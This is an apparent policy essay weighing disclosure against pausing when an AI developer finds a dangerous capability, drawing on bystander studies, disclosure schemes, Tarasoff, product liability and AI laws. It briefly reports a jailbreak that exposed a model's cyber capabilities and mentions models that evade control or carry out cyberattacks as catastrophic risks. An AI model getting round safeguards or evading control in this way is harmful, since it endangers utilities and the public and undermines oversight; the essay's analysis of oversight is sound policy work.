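The water-plant company might warn the cybersecurity agency, the energy ministry, two research institutes and a parliamentary committee, assuming that one of them will surely act. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the classic experiment on this assumption.

In one experiment, 72 New York University students, most of them women, sat in separate rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. The other voices they heard were all recordings. One was of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to choke and call for help. The students could not talk to the supposed other listeners or find out what they were doing. Of the women who thought nobody else could hear him, 85 per cent reported the seizure before his microphone cut out. This fell to 62 per cent of those who thought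 there was one other listener, and 31 per cent of those who thought there were four. The average response time rose from 52 seconds with no other listeners to 166 seconds with four.

Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. Each listener could think that the others shared the duty to help and any blame for failing to, or that somebody was probably already helping. Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought that they were undecided rather than indifferent. Afterwards, 26 of 65 students said that they hadn't known exactly what was happening, and 20 said that they had suspected a fake. Officials reading about a surprising capability could have both doubts, especially if they suspect that the warning is marketing.

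The victim needs only one listener to help. If each of n listeners independently helps with probability p, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With the experiment's figures, that is 85 per cent for one listener, 86 per cent for two and 84 per cent for five, so four extra listeners had not improved the victim's chance of help by the time the microphone cut out. They also made help slower. After 45 seconds, the victim had about an even chance of help from a lone listener and, by Darley and Latané's calculation, no chance from a group of five.

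If agencies behave like the students in the intercom experiment, a company that informs five of them is no more likely to get a response than one that informs a single agency, and it may wait longer. But unlike the students, agencies have assigned duties, so a cybersecurity agency whose job includes protecting waterworks can't so easily assume that the parliamentary committee will respond instead.

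*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, though the effect was smaller in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer's team, described by the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man begin to attack a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6 per cent of those who had company. When he was big and strong, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

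Evidence from real fights is more encouraging still. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. According to The Loh Down on Science's *Help Needed*, the odds that somebody would intervene rose by about 10 per cent with each extra bystander. PsyPost reports several limitations. The researchers counted even a calming touch as intervention, the footage came from nightlife districts where some bystanders had probably been drinking, and the study could not show that a larger crowd caused more people to help.

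The camera study is about the group and Darley and Latané's intercom experiment is mainly about the individual, so their findings are compatible. The settings also differ. People in a street can see the fight and one another, so they know whether anybody has stepped in. Confidential briefings are more like the intercom, because each agency knows about the danger without knowing what the others are doing. A developer can easily fix much of this by telling each recipient who else has the report and asking one of them, by name, to take charge. It should then check whether that recipient has accepted.

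### Passing on a decision and passing on information

People can sometimes escape blame for an unpopular decision by letting somebody else make it. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured how well this works in groups of four students in Zurich. In each group, player A decided how to divide 20 points. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair split gave A and player B 9 each and the other two players 1 each. A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the other two players could give up a point to take away up to seven from the others.

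The average punishments after an unfair split depended heavily on who had chosen it:

| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A handed over the choice | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after A handed over the choice | 2.98 | 0.68 |

The row for the die comes from a separate group of 132 students, in which A could hand the choice to a random draw but not to B. Even the draw protected A to some extent, since A lost 4.64 points in that group for choosing the unfair split directly. A players seem to have understood the advantage of handing over the choice, as 56 per cent did so when punishment was possible, compared with 17 per cent when it was not. Handing it over also earned them more than choosing either split themselves, and in a version with ten rounds it became more common as players gained experience.

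A gave B the decision itself, so these results do not show that disclosure shifts blame. After that, A could not prevent a fair split, and about 60 per cent of the B players who got the choice made one. A developer that sends its test records to an agency and keeps training has handed over only information, and it still decides whether the training continues. The equivalent of A's move would be a contract or law that let the agency make that decision and required the developer to accept it.

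Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility based on how much each player's action raises the chance of an unfair split. A player's responsibility is that player's share of the total increase. Based on the choices players actually made, the chance was about 39 per cent at the start, 40 per cent once A had handed over the choice, and 100 per cent once B had chosen the unfair split. That makes B responsible for about 98 per cent of the increase. The players who did the punishing were harder on A than this measure implies, since A lost about a quarter of the points they took from A and B.

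Under this measure, an agency that receives a disclosure but has no power over training has no share of the responsibility, because nothing it does can change the chance of harm from the successor. The developer keeps all of it. An agency that could delay training would have a share, because its failure to act would leave the risk higher than it could have been. The measure was designed for games with known moves and doesn't determine who ought to have the duty in the first place, but its result here matches the moral argument that warning someone who is powerless doesn't transfer any responsibility to them.

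Acting through an intermediary may reduce the blame observers assign even when it doesn't reduce responsibility according to the measure. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which a player could share $10 with a recipient or take some or all of it from an intermediary, who would then have less to share. If the player took the full $10, the intermediary had nothing to share and therefore no choice to make. Observers still punished the player less than one who had kept the money from the recipient directly. This is the closest experimental evidence that responsibility laundering can work through someone with no power. However, the experiment concerns money rather than information, and it shows how much blame people assign, which may differ from how much the player deserved.

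### Factories and restaurants

Governments have tried disclosure as an alternative to direct regulation for decades, and some of these schemes have produced many years of data. In 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal killed thousands of people, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. It requires factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and ground, but not to reduce those amounts. The government publishes the figures.

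James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies listed in the first published figures lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day of publication. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half over roughly a decade.

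It is less certain how much of that decline was real. The factories report their own figures, which are often estimates, and other environmental laws were getting stricter at the same time. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the large drops companies reported for lead and nitric acid did not appear in the readings. A developer that reports on its own models could likewise publish improvements that independent measurements would not confirm, and for a surprising capability there are usually no such measurements.

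Restaurant hygiene grades were long the standard example of successful disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the grade from their latest inspection in the window. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores improved, customers began to pay more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. This might work because customers see the grade when they are about to choose where to eat and have another restaurant nearby.

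In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined the illness figures using more hospital records and new data on illnesses that doctors have to report, and the 20 per cent effect disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the grades came in, so illness there would have fallen anyway. They found the same apparent benefit when they ran the analysis on other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

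The grades may still have been useful, and the reanalysis leaves open whether kitchens became cleaner. But people who design disclosure rules for AI sometimes cite hygiene grades as proof that publicity protects the public, and the evidence for that claim is now poor. In both schemes, the evidence that the published numbers improved is stronger than the evidence that the intended outcomes did.

### When publicity changes conduct

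In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared American and international disclosure schemes. They describe an "action cycle" that a scheme has to complete. People must receive the information when they are making a decision and act differently because of it. The company that disclosed it must then notice the change and find it worthwhile to change its own behaviour. A scheme can fail at any of these steps. One of their examples of failure is the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced after the attacks of September 2001. On an "orange" day, people knew that the danger was high but had almost no idea what to do.

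Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that disclosure rarely works and that lawmakers choose it because it is cheap and hardly anyone objects to it. For disclosure to work, somebody has to write the right rule, the company has to comply properly, and the audience has to notice the information, understand it and use it well. Each new disclosure also makes people less likely to read the rest. Even if a disclosure has a 70 per cent chance of getting through each of four stages, it gets through all of them only 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴).

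Most of their examples involve ordinary consumers facing loan documents, medical forms and terms of service. A national cybersecurity agency can employ people to read a long technical report, which removes some of the difficulty. But having expert readers doesn't help with the later part of the action cycle. If the agency understands the report but has no power over training, the company has nothing to respond to.

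Cain adds a warning about vague disclosures that applies to experts too. He and Moore gave 112 students suggested answers to factual questions, and the answers were 50 per cent too high or too low. For the population of the United States, then 281 million, they suggested either 422 million or 141 million. Some students learned that the person suggesting the answer was trying to make them answer too high. Others read only that the person "may have been trying" to influence them. Neither version significantly reduced the effect of the suggestion. If a developer publishes a reassuring risk estimate with a note about its commercial interests, readers may well remember the estimate and fail to correct for those interests.

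### Software flaws and deadlines

Coordinated disclosure of software flaws is probably the most useful precedent for AI developers. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, and either agrees on a publication date with the company or announces one. CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has generally allowed 45 days. The delay gives the company time to write a patch before attackers learn about the flaw, and the deadline stops it from putting the work off indefinitely.

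In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT and a second database to test whether publicly disclosing software flaws makes companies patch them faster. Once a flaw became public, the chance that the company would release a patch at any given moment rose to nearly two and a half times what it had been. For example, if a company's chance of finishing a patch on any given day rose from 2 to 5 per cent, the time needed to patch half of such flaws would fall from about 34 days to about 14. Companies also responded faster to more serious flaws, and makers of open-source software were faster than others.

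Arora and colleagues measured the speed of repairs, so their result can't show by itself that publication made users safer. A patch protects only the people who install it, and publication also helps attackers. Carlini and colleagues held back most details of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, for the same reason that CERT delays publication.

In software, an outsider finds the flaw and tells the maker, who can fix it, and publication puts pressure on the maker to do so. In most disclosures of AI capabilities, a frontier developer finds a surprising capability in its own model and tells outsiders, who mostly can't change the model, and nobody has set the developer a deadline. Some people have proposed extending software-flaw disclosure to AI capabilities, but copying only the reporting step would leave out the pressure that made companies act. To keep that pressure, someone outside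 the company would need to be able to set a deadline and impose consequences for missing it.

The comparison is much closer when the danger lies in somebody else's software. If the developer in the water-plant example tells the maker of the control system about the flaw its model exploited, the maker can repair it and the deadline works as usual. The developer is then in the researcher's position, and there is good evidence that its disclosure will speed up the repair. But a patch fixes only one flaw. The model and its successor can still look for others, and the successor may find them faster than the maker and the utilities can deal with them. Disclosure can do most of what a pause would do about a single flaw, but against the general skill of finding flaws, it gets some of them repaired while models find more.

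### What AI developers publish

AI developers publish a great deal, but the amount has not risen steadily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall reflects the addition of new companies and stricter questions, so it does not mean that every company became more secretive.

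The companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened after release. The Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one. The action cycle would predict roughly this, because a very bad score can affect a company's reputation, but hardly any customer chooses a model because its maker scored 70 rather than 50.

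The index counts what companies reveal, not how dangerous their models are or whether disclosure changed anything. A company could score well after publishing a full account of a reckless decision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked at agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents it covered had published no results from internal safety tests.

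There is much less research on whether anyone uses what developers do publish. The closest study is *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards* (2024), by Weixin Liang, Nazneen Rajani and colleagues. Model cards are short documents that describe what a model is for and how it performs. On Hugging Face, a website where people share models, the cards most often left out the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. Liang and colleagues then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads of those models rose somewhat. This suggests that people were reading the cards, or at least noticing them, but the experiment could not show whether anybody used the models more safely.

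This setting differs from that of a report about a dangerous capability, whose main readers would be officials and researchers. Even so, a thorough safety document can work as advertising. A study of what agencies did with the reports they received, and how long they took, would be far more useful than another count of what companies published.

### Recoverable losses and cheap responses

All of this evidence comes from harms that people can mostly recover from or learn from. The students with the coin jars lost less than a dollar. A restaurant customer who gets food poisoning usually recovers and eats somewhere else, and a factory that reports high emissions this year can report lower ones next year. Fung, Graham and Weil's action cycle has to repeat, since companies change after they see how people responded. If the first serious misuse of a capability killed a large number of people, or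 if thieves copied a model's files, there might be no second chance to correct the mistake.

Most of the recipients could also act with little effort. The bystander had to walk down a corridor, the diner had to cross the street, and an investor could sell shares with a phone call. Writing a patch took more work, but a software company already employed people who could do it. If the water utilities were told to replace their control systems, they would need months of work and money that they may not have. A government told that it may need to halt a frontier developer's training would face a decision that no ministry had made in any of these studies.

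These differences mostly count against relying on disclosure alone, because disclosure worked best where responding to it was easy. They matter less for the findings about people who disclose. An adviser who feels freer after giving a warning, or a company that leans towards the estimate it prefers, would probably do so whether the possible loss was five dollars or a city's water supply. Higher stakes might make a developer more careful, but they would also make a pause more expensive, giving the developer a stronger reason to believe that the warning was enough.

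## What the law requires and what recipients can do

Two lines of American cases about whether a warning is enough come closest to the AI question. One began with a therapist who heard a patient threaten to kill somebody, and the other concerns manufacturers who put a warning label on a dangerous machine they could have made safer. The AI statutes are much newer, and most specify only what a developer has to report and to whom.

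### The therapist who told the police

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but her parents later claimed that Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore decided that Poddar needed to be held for observation, so he told the campus police and followed up with a letter. Officers took Poddar into custody, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter and ordered his staff not to pursue the detention. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

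Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. Two years earlier, the court had described this as a duty to warn, but it broadened the duty after a rehearing. Depending on the circumstances, the therapist might have to warn the victim, tell someone who would pass the warning on, call the police, or take other reasonably necessary steps. The court allowed the parents to pursue their claim without deciding whether Moore and his colleagues had been careless, and the parties settled.

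The parents also sued the police and lost, because the officers had no special relationship with Tarasoff or Poddar and so had no duty to warn her. The therapists had informed the police, who had the power to detain Poddar but made a bad decision. The therapists still had to answer the claim that they should have done more.

California's legislature later narrowed the rule. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, a therapist can be liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and a law enforcement agency, whereas Moore had told only the police.

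A developer that tells only a government agency about a surprising capability has also done only half of what *Tarasoff* required, if it knows who is in danger. The company with the water-plant code knows, because the maker of the control software has a list of the utilities that run it. Many other capabilities have no such list, and *Tarasoff* is then much less help. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a violent young offender who had said that he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old. The same court refused to impose a duty to warn the local police or parents, because he had not named a victim and the judges doubted that such general warnings would do much good.

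A developer that cites section 43.92 to argue that a warning is enough is in a different position from Moore. Moore had not made Poddar dangerous, and his only means of stopping Poddar was to ask for his detention, which he did. A developer can restrict its model, withdraw it or stop training its successor. A court that applied the same standard of reasonable care to a developer would have to consider those steps too. *Tarasoff* therefore supports the view that telling an authority may not be enough, but it can't establish that a developer must also pause.

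### The label on the garbage truck

Product liability deals more directly with companies that create a danger. The standard summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It is not law, but courts often adopt its rules. Under section 2, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

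Under comment l to that section, a manufacturer that could reasonably have designed a risk out of its product has to do so, and may not rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. Warnings may never reach some users, and others may not pay attention or may have little motive to comply. In the comment's example, a worker loses his balance while jumping onto the back of a moving garbage truck, and the compacting blade severs his foot. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away, but he can still argue that it needed a guard, because no warning could have stopped him from slipping.

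The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, despite a label on the tyre warning that this could kill him, and the tyre exploded. The court let him recover damages because a safer design was available. The previous *Restatement*, from 1965, had allowed sellers to assume that people would read a warning and follow it.

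The rule has limits. If there is no reasonable alternative design, an adequate warning is normally enough. The water-plant company could argue that it cannot remove the model's ability to attack control software without also removing its ability to find and repair flaws in that software. An injured utility would reply that the company could have blocked such requests, or offered the full model only to customers it had checked. The risk must also have been foreseeable, which helps a developer that was genuinely surprised, but not one that launches after a tester has found the skill.

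If the company discovers the skill after the launch, the *Restatement* requires less. Section 10 requires a warning if a reasonable seller would give one, which depends partly on whether the seller can reach the people at risk and whether they can act on the warning. Under Section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government orders a recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and handles it carelessly. These rules are the best support in this body of law for disclosing a skill instead of pausing. However, the recall rule was written with cars and machines in mind, and recalling thousands of those is expensive and slow, while a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in minutes.

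Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, but that preliminary ruling does not bind other courts. Product liability rules apply to products that a company sells or distributes, so they can support withholding or redesigning a release. They are little use against the training of a successor or its use by the company's own engineers, although ordinary negligence law could apply to an accident during either.

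### What the AI statutes require

The AI laws in this table all make developers report something, but none of them gives anybody an express power to stop training.

| Law | What a developer must report | Recipient | Deadline | Do unreleased models count? | Can the recipient stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; summaries normally every three months | Yes | No |
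| New York's RAISE Act as amended, in force from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Models large enough to be presumed to carry systemic risk; serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | Two weeks for a large model; "without undue delay" for incidents | Partly | Release, yes; training, no express power |
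| EU code of practice, voluntary | A risk report on each model; serious incidents | AI Office | Report before release; 2 to 15 days for incidents, depending on the harm | Yes | As under the Act |

Illinois passed another law, SB 315, in early 2026, and Anthropic supported it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation and contrasts all three with the "more serious and binding" rules he now wants.

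In California, the 24-hour reports go to an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police. The other incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which has to review them. According to the text of the statute on CounselStack, a legal database, the office may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public gets an annual report with anonymised and combined information. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports due, lists 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first.

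So a California agency may know about a danger that the people exposed to it have never heard of. Some of this secrecy is sensible, but the agency has no duty to warn a utility and no power to make the developer do anything about the model.

California also sets few standards for what developers disclose. According to a state legislative analysis written before the bill became law, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards." Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which the analysis defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

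The water-plant code might not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many people it could harm. The definition covers expert help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model that evades control, and a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal asks for the code and then runs the attack himself, a human is in charge throughout. The company's lawyer could reasonably advise that the finding does not belong in the quarterly summary or in the risk summary that large developers publish with a new model.

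European law fits this case better. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Large training runs take months to plan, so this notice can come before a model is finished. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code of practice, which requires every signatory to assess the risk of cyber offence. A signatory would have to analyse the water-plant code in the report it sends to the AI Office before release. If somebody used that code to seriously and irreversibly disrupt a waterworks, the developer would have two days to report it.

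The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer if it refuses. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company that counts as large under the law. But the EU Act mainly regulates models on the market. It exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, and an American company could keep a model out of Europe and use it at home to build the next one.

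Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks regulators rely too much on release as a checkpoint. Companies want to launch quickly, so testers will be under pressure to rush any test required before release. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she said it would be better to assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not customers can use them. California's quarterly summaries are a weak version of this, because the company assesses itself.

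### Rules that a report cannot satisfy

A developer can meet a reporting duty without changing its plans, but not a rule that forbids the next step. The clearest rule of this kind is in the EU's code of practice. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable or soon will be, signatories must reduce them before continuing, and may have to withhold or recall the model. A signatory that kept training despite an unacceptable risk would break this promise, even if it had reported the risk fully to the AI Office.

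The commitment to stop in the EU's code of practice is limited because the developer writes and applies the criteria for an acceptable risk, although the AI Office can challenge the result. Signing the code is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements, which are less specific about stopping.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk, and to follow it. If the developer promises in its framework to pause training when a model crosses some threshold, it breaks the law by reporting the crossing and continuing to train, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. If it promises only to report the crossing, the law requires only a report. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.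 Because it can rewrite its own legal duty, it has an incentive to promise little. Zvi Mowshowitz sees a related problem in Anthropic's decision to write a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. He writes that the company has shown it will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real".

Lawmakers have tried to go beyond requiring disclosure, mostly without success. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar ban on deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and removed the ban, which left New York, like California,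 with a duty to disclose.

This history does not prove that legislators thought disclosure was enough, because companies lobbied hard against SB 1047 and a reporting law is much easier to pass. Amodei gives a more principled reason for starting with disclosure. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the important ones. In his view, developers should first report what they found, so that legislators could use the evidence to write better laws later. By June 2026 he thought this preparation for regulation had gone on long enough, because models like Claude Mythos Preview had made the danger plain.

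### Ninety minutes in June

A government may be able to stop a model without any AI statute. In June 2026 Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told US officials about a jailbreak (an input that gets around a model's safeguards) that could expose the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Sources told Axios that Anthropic then had 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. The government imposed strict export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline entirely.

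This weakens the claim that the US government cannot act on what developers disclose to it. If officials are alarmed enough, they can use a power meant for something else. A developer deciding what to report now has to consider that the report could lead to a shutdown, which makes disclosure more meaningful but also gives the developer a reason to play down the finding.

But the episode is a poor model for handling disclosures. Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large American banks planned to use it. A small research group with the same evidence might not have known whom to call. The public did not know what evidence would justify such an order, or how anyone would check that the decision was right. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, called the process "very ad hoc". An order to take down models also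 does not by itself restrict the training of new ones, so a developer would be exaggerating if it cited export controls as proof that the government could have stopped its training.

The same month, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. A summary published with *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, from the Executive Office of the President, mentions classified benchmarks for AI models. Amodei welcomed the order as a small step but wanted mandatory tests and the power to act on the results.

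### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the company's board reads the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

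The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It carries no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not name a common auditor or a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

The accord covers training, which most of the statutes barely touch, and a board committee can order its own company to stop, which the Office of Emergency Services cannot do. But directors also owe duties to shareholders, who may lose a great deal from a pause. The auditor is independent, unlike the directors, but can only report to them. If the water-plant company signed the accord, its auditor could warn the committee that the successor was likely to be more dangerous, and the committee could still decide to continue without breaking the accord or giving anyone outside the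 company a say.

### Amodei's two proposals

Amodei's June essay compares frontier models to airliners and proposes that a qualified third party test models above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or deter the deployment of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted this power limited to those dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published with the essay, calls for authority "with teeth" but warns against giving regulators too much.

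That power would have covered the launch of the model with the water-plant code, but not its use by four hundred people inside the company or the training of its successor. The essay published on 30 November went much further. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, developers would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. An authority with clear procedures could stop any of these activities if the model posed an unacceptable risk to society. It could also stop training or deployment if a model reached a certain level of capability without matching security and safeguards, and extend the proposed 60- to 90-day wait before developers use a new model to help build the next one.

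The proposals differ in what happens when the authority does nothing. An airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, so it stays on the ground if the regulator does not act. Under a power to block, the company may usually go ahead unless somebody intervenes, so an agency with two technical staff and a year's backlog would let almost everything through. The waiting period is better protection against a slow regulator, because it holds the company back for at least two months whether or not anyone has read the report. After that, the work would continue if the authority did nothing.

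Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants to keep existing liability. In passages that thezvi quotes, he writes that companies should be responsible for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. If filing the required reports gave a developer immunity, disclosure would satisfy its legal duty, and an injured utility could no longer use the rule about warnings and design to argue that the developer should have held the model back.

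He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. The November proposal would let a government impose a pause on a particular model or company for a stated reason, which is compatible with thinking the industry as a whole should continue.

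### Who would benefit from a power to halt

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is mainly about the cost of compliance for small companies. The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House of Representatives, partly addresses this by putting its heaviest duties on the largest companies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would need continuing assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter critical of the bill, amuseonx concedes that "a garage lab" would not face a licensing board on its first day.

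The newsletter warns that very few organisations may qualify as assessors. If three firms can do the work and each appointment takes nine months, a growing company could run out of money while it waits, and the shortage would have the effect of a ban. Established companies would have the staff and contacts to get assessed first. The newsletter also cites a report that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the bill. The bill's sponsors evidently foresaw some of this, since the bill would require Congress's audit office to study the market for assessors every year.

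The cost argument is much less convincing against a power to halt the most dangerous training runs, because only a few companies, including Anthropic, can afford them. Capture could still affect how officials used that power. A leading company might persuade a friendly agency that its own model was safe and a rival's was not, or a president might punish a company that had annoyed him. Amodei's limits on political favouritism are meant to address this, but a statute would have to specify who hears an appeal and how quickly. The FRONTIER Act offers an administrative review of emergency restrictions and limited access to the courts.

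Other critics think the proposals would leave too much to the companies. Mowshowitz likes mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a rule for them that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. The same goes for tests, which the large developers already run. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that regulation "should never come from industry", comparing this to the separation of referees and players in sport. Representative Greg Casar replied to Amodei's November essay that laws were better than blog posts. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent ban would leave no pause for disclosure to replace.

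### What Congress had and had not done

Several federal bills in the autumn of 2026 would have given the recipient of a warning real power to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way of shutting them down. WLRN's survey of the pending legislation, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), covers both bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were also negotiating a draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. That draft would override state AI laws, so gaining a federal power to act might mean losing some of the reporting duties already in state law.

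"Imminent" could be the most important word in the FRONTIER Act. A model that can write attack code poses an ongoing risk, but a company could argue for months that no particular catastrophe was about to happen. A power that can only be used in an emergency is also hard to apply to a training run, because the dangerous model does not exist yet. The capability thresholds in Amodei's November proposal would suit that case better, because an official would only have to show that the safeguards were missing.

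None of these bills had become law by early December. The House had only one week to act in September before recessing for the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed. On 30 November, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described federal legislation as largely stalled, though the Democrats won those elections and could change that when they take over both chambers in January. The binding rules were therefore the state laws and the EU's, and New York's had not yet taken effect.

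The new Congress could probably pass an AI bill. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, it has at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which the article describes as attainable because several Republican senators also want action. Trump is the harder obstacle because he opposes binding rules and can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so if every Democrat voted in favour, up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

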